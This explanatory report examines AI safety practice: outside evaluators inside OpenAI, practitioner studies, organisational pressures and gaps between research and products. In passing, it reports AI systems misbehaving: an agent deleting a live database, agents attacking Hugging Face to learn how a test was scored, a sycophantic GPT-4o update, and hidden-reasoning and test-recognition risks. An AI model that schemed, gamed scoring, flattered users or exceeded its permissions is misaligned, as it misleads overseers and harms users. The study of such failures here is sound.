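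The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers may therefore learn that evidence is missing without learning what it was. That is better than not knowing, but they still have to rely on Apollo's judgement.

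Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, by examining four claims:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- demanding tests and red teaming do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it while staff used them
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

This is close to a safety case, with outsiders looking for the defeaters. The claims also depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, OpenAI might find no attempts in its staff's sessions only because it had missed them, and a model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Apollo would then have to rely mostly on the training records, which may not settle the question either, because a reward that looks harmless can teach a model something its developers never intended.

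## Who does safety work in companies, and under what pressures

An outside evaluator may find a serious flaw in a product, but someone inside the company still has to fix it, and may have to delay a release to do so. That person needs time, the right skills, and enough authority that a product manager has to listen.

Most research on this subject concerns "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The tasks studied most often were testing for fairness, making models' outputs understandable, and documentation. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about a carmaker's hazard analysis, although launch deadlines and unclear authority can disrupt that work too.

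### What improved and what didn't

| Area | What improved | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | More practitioners recognise the issues | Many lack the training to choose a test or interpret its result |
| Organisation | Companies have created specialist jobs and regular procedures | The specialists lack staff, time and money |
| Tools | More teams use toolkits, checklists and standard documents | Most of these are too general for a particular product |
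| Outside contact | More teams consult users and experts | They often do so late, and experts are expensive |

In studies from before 2022, fairness testing typically began after a public incident or because one employee cared about it. Some developers discovered biases only "by happenstance". Later studies describe established procedures, and a few describe practitioners whose performance targets include good documentation. The best evidence that attitudes changed comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Many other comparisons involve different people at different times, so some of the apparent change may come from who agreed to take part.

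More teams now use fairness toolkits, which are programs that compare a model's results across groups of people. These can give false reassurance to someone who doesn't understand them. Studies have found that some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from their data, or ran every available measure and used the results to justify the model. If a hiring model gives lower scores to people with career breaks, and women have more of them, deleting the column leaves that penalty in place and makes the gap between men and women harder to measure.

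More than 100 of the 161 studies reported that tools or guidelines were too abstract for real development work, but only 19 proposed one designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Standard fairness toolkits, for example, don't assess whether a chatbot manipulates someone's emotions over a long conversation.

Contact with affected people is difficult for practical reasons. Some teams wanted outside experts to evaluate a model but couldn't match their schedules or pay them. In healthcare, privacy rules kept developers from showing internal data to clinicians. Annotators, the people who label training data, had few ways to report biased instructions. This matters because practitioners' priorities differ from the public's. In a survey that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined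 to put safety and privacy first.

### How far to trust the interviews

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal how a problem arises, since a manager can explain why her team skipped a test, but they can't show how common the problem is. More than 120 of the studies mention weak organisational support, but that doesn't mean three quarters of companies have this problem, because researchers often ask about difficulties and recruit people who care about the subject.

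Interviews cannot show that a company with a responsible AI team causes less harm than one without. To show that, researchers would have to compare error rates or injuries at similar companies, and allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to create such teams.

The participants are also concentrated in a few countries. Deng and colleagues give two different figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80 percent and 38 percent. The United States is the largest group by either figure, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Surveys, at least, can draw on a wider sample. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) reached 414 people in 43 countries.

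Most of the studies concern older kinds of model, and the developers of frontier AI have barely been studied. Research on generative AI in ordinary companies has continued since the review's cut-off. One example is *Results-Actionability Gap*, whose participants had no dedicated infrastructure for evaluating their products.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which created Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose adoption they count as progress, and one of them co-wrote the report describing it. All nine had published studies that qualified for the review. These ties may have made them generous about what counts as progress, but their main complaint, that companies don't support this work properly, is unflattering to a large employer like Microsoft.

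### Data scientists, engineers and product managers

Safety problems can also arise when nobody in particular is responsible for a part of the system. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants, some of whom may have been counted more than once. Twelve of the studies reported that teams lacked necessary skills, and 11 reported trouble working across disciplines. Data scientists often didn't know how engineers test software, engineers often didn't understand models, and neither group communicated well with the business side. Teams also disagreed about who was responsible for what.

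Seventeen studies reported unrealistic expectations, such as customers who demanded a model with no false alarms. If the data scientist knows this is impossible but the product manager has already promised it, the team may never discuss how many false alarms would be acceptable. Fifteen studies found that teams usually didn't think about monitoring and future changes until after launch. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, because the researchers asked different questions and may not have asked about a problem that their study doesn't mention.

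In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund analysed 66 hours of talks and conversations recorded between 2020 and 2022 by a professional community for people who put machine learning into live products. They identified 17 recurring bad patterns and traced many of them to management. One speaker described a developer whose model worked in training but failed when it went live. The developer later discovered by chance that he had trained it on only one of several data streams.

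In some cases, one team changed how it calculated a value without knowing that another team's model depended on it. This could be dangerous in a hospital. If a laboratory switched from reporting blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a high reading of 180 would become 10, and a model expecting the old unit would treat it as dangerously low. An automatic check could catch the change, but someone has to be responsible for writing the check and responding to its alerts.

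Managers sometimes hired the wrong people for the job. One company kept recruiting data scientists when it needed engineers to build and maintain its data systems. When a speaker asked whether data scientists were the right people to hire, the answer was "It has data in the title". Teams that built their own systems sometimes ignored the company's security standards.

The speakers often blamed management, even though more than half of them held management or other leading positions. Mailach and Siegmund left ethics and legal concerns out of their analysis. Their study shows how coordination fails, but the consequences for safety are mostly an inference.

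### Responsibility without authority

Even a company with the right specialists may not let them change anything. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly and agreed that the work mattered, but the specialists generally couldn't require a change before a launch, so they had to persuade people. One, called Dave in the paper, would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results.

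Persuasion works only on people who are willing to listen. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large technology company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that fairness issues "rarely surface".

Dave left an earlier employer where he had started the ethics work. He expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would have to tell the team to cancel the launch, with nothing to protect him. One intern had three bosses in three months. Such reorganisations weaken a specialist's position further, because someone without formal authority depends on personal contacts.

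Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who did talk may have been unusually frustrated, or the worst cases may be among those who couldn't talk. But algorithm auditors, not just employees, report similar problems. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80 percent of auditors said they had made recommendations that weren't carried out.

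Kroll and colleagues draw lessons from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They recommend senior jobs dedicated to safety and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for problems. A senior title probably helps most when the person holding it has a defined role in release decisions, as at Waymo.

### Deadlines and rewards for launching

Product teams often consulted the specialists only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. One former employee of a large company recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Specialists had better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

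The timing of a review matters because fixing a problem often takes much longer than finding it. Suppose it takes two weeks to find that a model works badly for older users, and six weeks to collect better data, retrain the model and test it again. A team that asks for the review three months before launch has time for both, but a team that asks two weeks before must delay the launch by six weeks or release a product with a known fault.

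The product manager who decides whether to release a feature is usually judged on measures such as revenue or monthly users. Suppose a feature would earn $1 million but has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so the company should not release it. But a manager who releases it will look right 98 percent of the time, and may be promoted before anything goes wrong. If a safety specialist stops the release, nobody will see the loss they prevented.

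Specialists may also have to meet a much higher standard of proof. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users active had to find evidence that slowing people down would cost less than the harm it prevented. He said he never saw evidence strong enough to persuade the company. OpenAI likewise trusted favourable user data over its testers' unease when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

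One obvious remedy is to give safety its own metric. Dave, one of the specialists, had heard that it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made an ethics measure one of the company's main goals. But when engineers who tried fairness toolkits asked him and his colleagues what score they had to reach, there was often no clear answer. Rewarding people for documentation is easier, but it may produce more documents without making the product safer.

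### Small firms without specialists

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at organisations such as startups, a city government and companies outside the technology industry. Employees there generally had more power to make decisions than those at the largest technology companies, but less money and no research team to ask. As a result, a startup's technology chief may never find a fault that a specialist at a large company might catch, even though the chief could stop the launch and the specialist might not be able to.

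One pet-care startup trained a model on videos of dogs. The model's performance could drop unpredictably whenever the startup added data and retrained it. Large companies often handle this by training a model several times on the same data and releasing the best version. Only one organisation in the study did this, and the startup couldn't afford to. Instead, it added new kinds of data as rarely as possible, which kept the model stable but could also prolong its mistakes on unusual dogs.

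The same habit would be more serious in medicine. An executive at a diagnostics startup called its model's blind spots "low risk", because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of a $50 or $60 one. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not consider this low risk. Several of the organisations also relied on a person to overrule the model when it was wrong, although research shows that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

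Investors can add to the pressure. Some teams used high accuracy to reassure them, which can lead teams to delay collecting more varied data. Deng and colleagues conclude that startups find it harder than large companies to support this work.

### When customers and regulators give safety work weight

Safety work can sometimes align with commercial goals. One specialist whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Appealing to commercial interests works best when the customer is also the person at risk. It works less well for a robotaxi, which might hit a pedestrian who isn't a customer.

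A founder quoted in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) said that the company's ethical approach appealed to some investors and put others off. At least one suggested giving the product away and selling the users' data. The company looked for investors who could accept losing some revenue, and it turned down some of its clients' requests.

Of the 225 AI startups studied in *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), 58 percent had written ethical principles, but many of those had never made a sacrifice to follow them, such as discarding training data or refusing a sale. Startups were more likely to have made such a sacrifice if they shared data with large technology firms and had experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Large firms may demand higher standards from their partners, but they may also choose startups that were already careful.

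A survey of AI startups found that 58 percent had ethical principles, but only about 6 percent of the startups contacted replied. If 20 percent of those that didn't reply had principles, the true share would be about 22 percent. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports a later round with 376 replies, in which 59 percent had principles but only 36 percent had sought expert advice.

Regulation gives specialists an argument that a company's lawyers will take seriously. Practitioners in Europe often said they first learned about these issues through the GDPR, and even laws that weren't yet in force, such as the EU's AI Act, led companies to create jobs and set aside money. Regulation may be the most useful way to get companies to address risks to people who aren't customers.

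A legal duty to do safety work can still produce very little of it. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave the work to anyone qualified to do it. Deng and colleagues call this danger "symbolic compliance" and suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Regulators could also ask for examples of releases that a company's specialists delayed or changed. A company that finds problems early might have few delays to report, but it should have many changes.

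## What researchers study and what practitioners need

Product teams look to research for help with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as reliably telling a flattering chatbot from a helpful one. Some of that research comes from universities, and some comes from researchers at companies such as Google and OpenAI, who publish papers and usually hold separate jobs from the engineers who release and repair products. An academic interested in flattery might write a test that anyone can run on any model, while a company researcher might change how the company trains its next model. The product team wants to know this week whether the current version flatters people more than the last one did, and whether to withdraw it.

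### Two research agendas

Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most discussion of AI's risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Olah was announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five problems that researchers could start on at once and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed four broader areas. Academics took up these agendas, but industry researchers helped write them. Four of the six people who wrote the first paper worked at Google or OpenAI, as did two of the four who wrote the second.

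| Year | Problem | What researchers wanted | Where companies later met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Side effects | Agents that don't damage things their goal leaves out | Replit's agent deleted a live database |
| 2016 | Reward hacking | Agents that don't score well by defeating the purpose of the task | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scored |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise work that people can't afford to check in full | OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a cheap sign of a good reply |
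| 2016 | Safe exploration | Agents that can learn by trial without doing serious harm | Less visible so far, since most products do their learning before release |
| 2016 | Distributional shift | Models that cope when conditions differ from training | Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported |
| 2021 | Robustness | Models that withstand rare events and attacks | Researchers got disguised malware past Gmail's checks |
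| 2021 | Monitoring | Detectors for misuse and hidden behaviour that don't tire people with false alarms | Engineers ignored most of their alerts |
| 2021 | Alignment | Goals that reflect what people value, and that a model can't game | A ChatGPT update flattered its users |
| 2021 | Systemic safety | Protection for the computers and institutions around a model | AI agents broke into outside organisations during security tests |

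The agendas named these problems well in advance, but they did not identify particular faults in products. Hendrycks and colleagues warned about rare situations on the road and listed stop signs that a car should ignore, such as one on a shirt or on the side of a bus. A school bus's sign is harder to handle because a car must ignore it when it is folded and obey it when it swings out. Waymo's cars later drove past school buses with the sign out, at first because of a software rule against blocking buses. A researcher could have predicted trouble with unusual stop signs, but finding that rule required knowledge of Waymo's software.

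Neither list includes releasing a new version in stages, repairing a live one, or deciding who is responsible for it. Product teams have to deal with these tasks, which a researcher with a model in a laboratory can ignore.

### What product teams said about fairness research

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was an early comparison of research with practice. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, and the fifth began the project as an intern there.

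Fairness researchers had mostly treated a model's training data as fixed and looked for ways to correct the model, while product teams more often changed the data. Of the about 56 people in the survey whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 percent had collected more data, the most common remedy. One team built essay-grading software that needed examples of high-scoring essays by Black students to grade those students fairly, but the team's data contained few. The team wanted to know which schools to collect essays from before paying people to score them, and a better algorithm for a fixed set of essays would not have helped them decide.

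Researchers' methods also tended to require knowing each person's race or sex. Companies that sell software to American schools usually can't collect this, and may know only the demographic make-up of a whole school. Those figures can mislead if only the gifted students use the product. A team working on hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using it.

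Sometimes the best fix was outside the model. An image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". The captions became less informative, but they no longer repeated the stereotype.

About half of those surveyed said their teams often found serious problems only after release. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press, so the people they interviewed may have cared more than usual about fairness. The survey also gives little evidence of which tools teams needed most, because when respondents were asked whether each proposed tool would be useful, a majority said yes to nearly all of them.

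Some of this has changed. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than in the 2019 study, though the two samples differed. More teams now look for bias in their training data at the start of a project and use customers' complaints in their audits. But generative AI has made fairness harder to assess. A team can compare how often a hiring model rejects men and women, but it is much less clear what a fair answer from a chatbot would be, or which groups to compare.

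### What AI researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability.

The study divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies had 1,527. Safety and reliability made up about 12 percent of the academic papers and 17 percent of the corporate ones, so company researchers weren't neglecting safety in general.

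Strauss and colleagues then searched for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. They found 217 academic papers and 67 corporate ones, which is 6 percent and 4 percent of each group's papers on generative AI. (These are not percentages of the safety papers.) The shares in this table follow from their counts:

| Topic | Academic papers | Share | Corporate papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
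| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

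Strauss and colleagues conclude that corporate labs "severely neglect" the risks of products in use. Their figures suggest that universities neglected them too. Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than universities did, but twice the share to accuracy. Without medicine and misinformation, the share of papers on the risks of products in use would be almost the same, at 3.2 percent for universities and 3.5 percent for companies.

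None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although many companies rely on filters to keep harmful text from their users. A product team choosing a filter would have found very little research from these institutions on how well filters work in practice.

Safety papers by company researchers were mostly about alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and about testing and evaluation. This work happens largely before release. University researchers gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Companies' choices of topic also influence what other researchers study, since corporate papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers 22.

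### How far to trust the count

To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "privacy" or "testing". A language model then used the titles and abstracts to reject papers that weren't about safety and sort the rest into eight categories. Strauss and colleagues give three different names for this model (o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini) and don't report how often it agreed with a human reader.

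For the high-risk topics, they relied on keywords alone. They counted a paper as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. This could miss a study of chatbots that advise "patients", yet include a study that tests a model on old hospital records when no hospital uses that model. They counted any paper that mentioned the word "financial" as a finance paper. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were also safety papers, so the share of research on harm in these fields may be lower than the table suggests.

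The comparison also depends on how the categories are defined. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as work done before release, and the model classified several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment or other categories. Flattery later became a serious problem in a live product, so some of the research they label "pre-deployment" studied behaviour that matters a great deal after release.

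A few figures are inconsistent. In one table, the row for all generative AI papers adds up to 8,261. It evidently leaves out the 1,178 safety papers, which would bring the total to 9,439. The topic counts add up to 220 and 70 instead of 217 and 67, probably because some papers matched two topics. The text gives 57 academic papers on medicine, but the table has 53. The text also puts the ratio of academic to corporate papers on medicine and misinformation at three or five to one, but the counts give about six to one. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that papers on these subjects were rare.

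The March 2025 cut-off is more important. OpenAI released its sycophantic update the following month, and company researchers have since published studies closely tied to live products, such as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations and Google's work on Gmail's malware checks. The count also leaves out system cards, in which companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and anything product teams learn but don't publish. It is therefore reasonable evidence of what these institutions published up to early 2025, but weak evidence of what companies know now.

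*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a later count that covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorts the papers by field, so it doesn't show whether researchers had turned to live systems. About 45 percent were purely about safety, 46 percent purely about ethics, and the rest mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 83 percent of collaborations stay within one field, but that figure is hard to interpret because more than half of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Dividing the work this way is awkward for a product team, because the same chatbot may insult a minority group and disobey an instruction to stop.

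### Why the priorities differ

Outside researchers can rarely see how people use a commercial AI system. Companies hold the conversations, error records and reports of harm, while academics depend on news stories and old or limited collections of chats. This lack of access explains much of what academics study, since nobody can measure drift in a live model without its inputs. It doesn't explain why companies, which have the data, published so little on medicine or persuasion.

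Commercial and legal risk is a better explanation in the companies' case. A study showing that a chatbot makes people dependent could help future plaintiffs. By early 2025, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, faced suits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues also cite reporting that Google DeepMind may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

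Product teams have similar fears. Many people Holstein and colleagues approached refused to be interviewed because they were afraid of leaks to the press or of revealing trade secrets. None of this shows that a company suppressed a particular study, and companies sometimes publish damaging findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did about their agents in 2026.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examines why so few researchers in AI safety and ethics study people directly, using a survey of 93 researchers, most of them academics, and 17 interviews. Most agreed that such studies are valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers valued these studies less than others did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

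Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably already interested in the subject. Their findings still plausibly explain academic habits. A researcher can run a benchmark in days and compare the score with everyone else's, whereas following 500 chatbot users for six months may take up much of a doctorate.

Laboratory tests can also measure the wrong thing for a product team. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed work on AI security for power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Researchers often assume they can inspect a model and test it offline, but operators have to keep the service running, often with old equipment and a supplier's model they can't inspect.

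Researchers usually score a detector by its accuracy, while operators need to know how long it takes to get from the first sign of trouble to a safe state. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, the monitoring would have scored well for detection, but stopping the agent took hours. Thapa and colleagues based their comparison on published sources and didn't observe operators at work, so they can't say how often good detectors fail because the response is too slow.

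Strauss and colleagues also argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of concern about existential risk, which directs attention to unlikely future catastrophes and away from present harm. But counting papers can't show why people wrote them, and Amodei and colleagues said that researchers needn't invoke extreme scenarios to study accidents. Alignment research also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it.

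Lack of data and the cost of studying people probably explain most of the universities' choices. The legal and commercial risks of publishing seem to matter more to company researchers. Product teams have another reason to publish little, since their employers reward them for launching the next version.

### The case for studying problems early

Researchers would have started studying reward hacking years too late if they had waited for product teams to report it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described how a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. If its designer instead rewarded it for using bleach, because clean offices use more of it, the robot might pour the bleach down the drain. The systems of the time were simple enough for engineers to correct such mistakes cheaply. For example, if an advertising system promoted the wrong ads, the company could replace it after losing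 a little revenue. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned problems of this kind into small test environments. As expected, standard learning agents scored well on the reward they could see but failed to do what the designers wanted, because they had no mechanism for dealing with the difference. These environments were nothing like a product, but they let researchers study the failure at almost no risk, nine years before the attack on Hugging Face.

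Amodei and colleagues also suggested remedies that a company could use today. One is to isolate an agent from the system that scores it. Another is the trip wire, a weakness that engineers plant and monitor so that they can stop an agent that exploits it. A third is to combine several rewards, which may be harder to game than one, though they warned that some bad behaviour could still score well on all, or enough, of them. OpenAI combined several reward signals when it trained the GPT-4o update, and the model still learned to flatter people.

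Successful predictions are easy to pick out in hindsight. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested building systems that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, as a step towards finding flaws in the goals people set for AI. Product teams have had little obvious use for that idea. But a research field can still be useful when many of its ideas come to nothing, if a few prepare companies for serious failures.

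Early research helps a product only if someone turns it into a test that can delay a release. As Strauss and colleagues recount, a 2023 study of sycophancy by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that models tend to favour agreeable answers over better ones, probably because they are trained on people's ratings. Researchers had studied the right problem, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

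### Opening companies' records to researchers

Strauss and colleagues want developers of high-risk applications to share three kinds of data through a secure connection: records of events, traces of what the system did at each step, and a description of each model's version, training and known limits. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Researchers could use this data to check whether an assistant built to hold people's attention pushes them towards extreme material, which they can't find out from the model alone.

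Limited samples would be a poor way to study rare harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, a researcher with 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a case. The event records would also use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the data reveals almost nothing about any one person. This works for estimating how many people ask about medicines, but someone investigating a dangerous answer needs to read the conversation.

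Conversation logs don't show what users did next. A log may show that a chatbot told someone to skip a dose, but not whether the person skipped it or became ill. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with users or link the logs to medical records, which raises much greater privacy problems. The developer also may not have the most useful records. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individuals, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not the businesses that build products on its models.

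Strauss and colleagues say that sharing would take companies little extra effort, because existing monitoring programs already store traces in similar formats, but they don't estimate how much. Recording the data is probably easier than making it safe to share, since people mention their illnesses, employers and relatives in ordinary sentences, and software can't reliably remove these details.

By 2019, researchers had proposed encryption that would let auditors use data on race or sex without seeing anyone's details. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that year that they expected much of the difficulty to be persuading people that it was secure.

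The proposal includes legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who study it. Without this protection, companies might keep fewer records. Strauss and colleagues compare this to American banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and can't be sued for doing so in good faith. But those reports go to a government agency, and the law forbids anyone to reveal that they exist, so the comparison supports access for regulators better than access for academics. Any protection should also be narrow. A company shouldn't be sued merely for sharing a log, but if the log shows that its product injured someone, it should still be liable.

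The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have closer access than this plan would give most academics. But there are few of them, and they mainly study whether models misbehave, not what happens to patients or lonely people who use them.

Researchers could get some of the benefit of a company's chatbot conversations without receiving them. They could publish a question and a method in advance, have the company run the analysis on its full records, and publish the answer whatever it was. An independent auditor would need to check the work, because the company would be evaluating its own product. This would suit questions that can be answered by counting, such as how often a chatbot recommends a dose, but it would rarely uncover harms nobody had thought to ask about.
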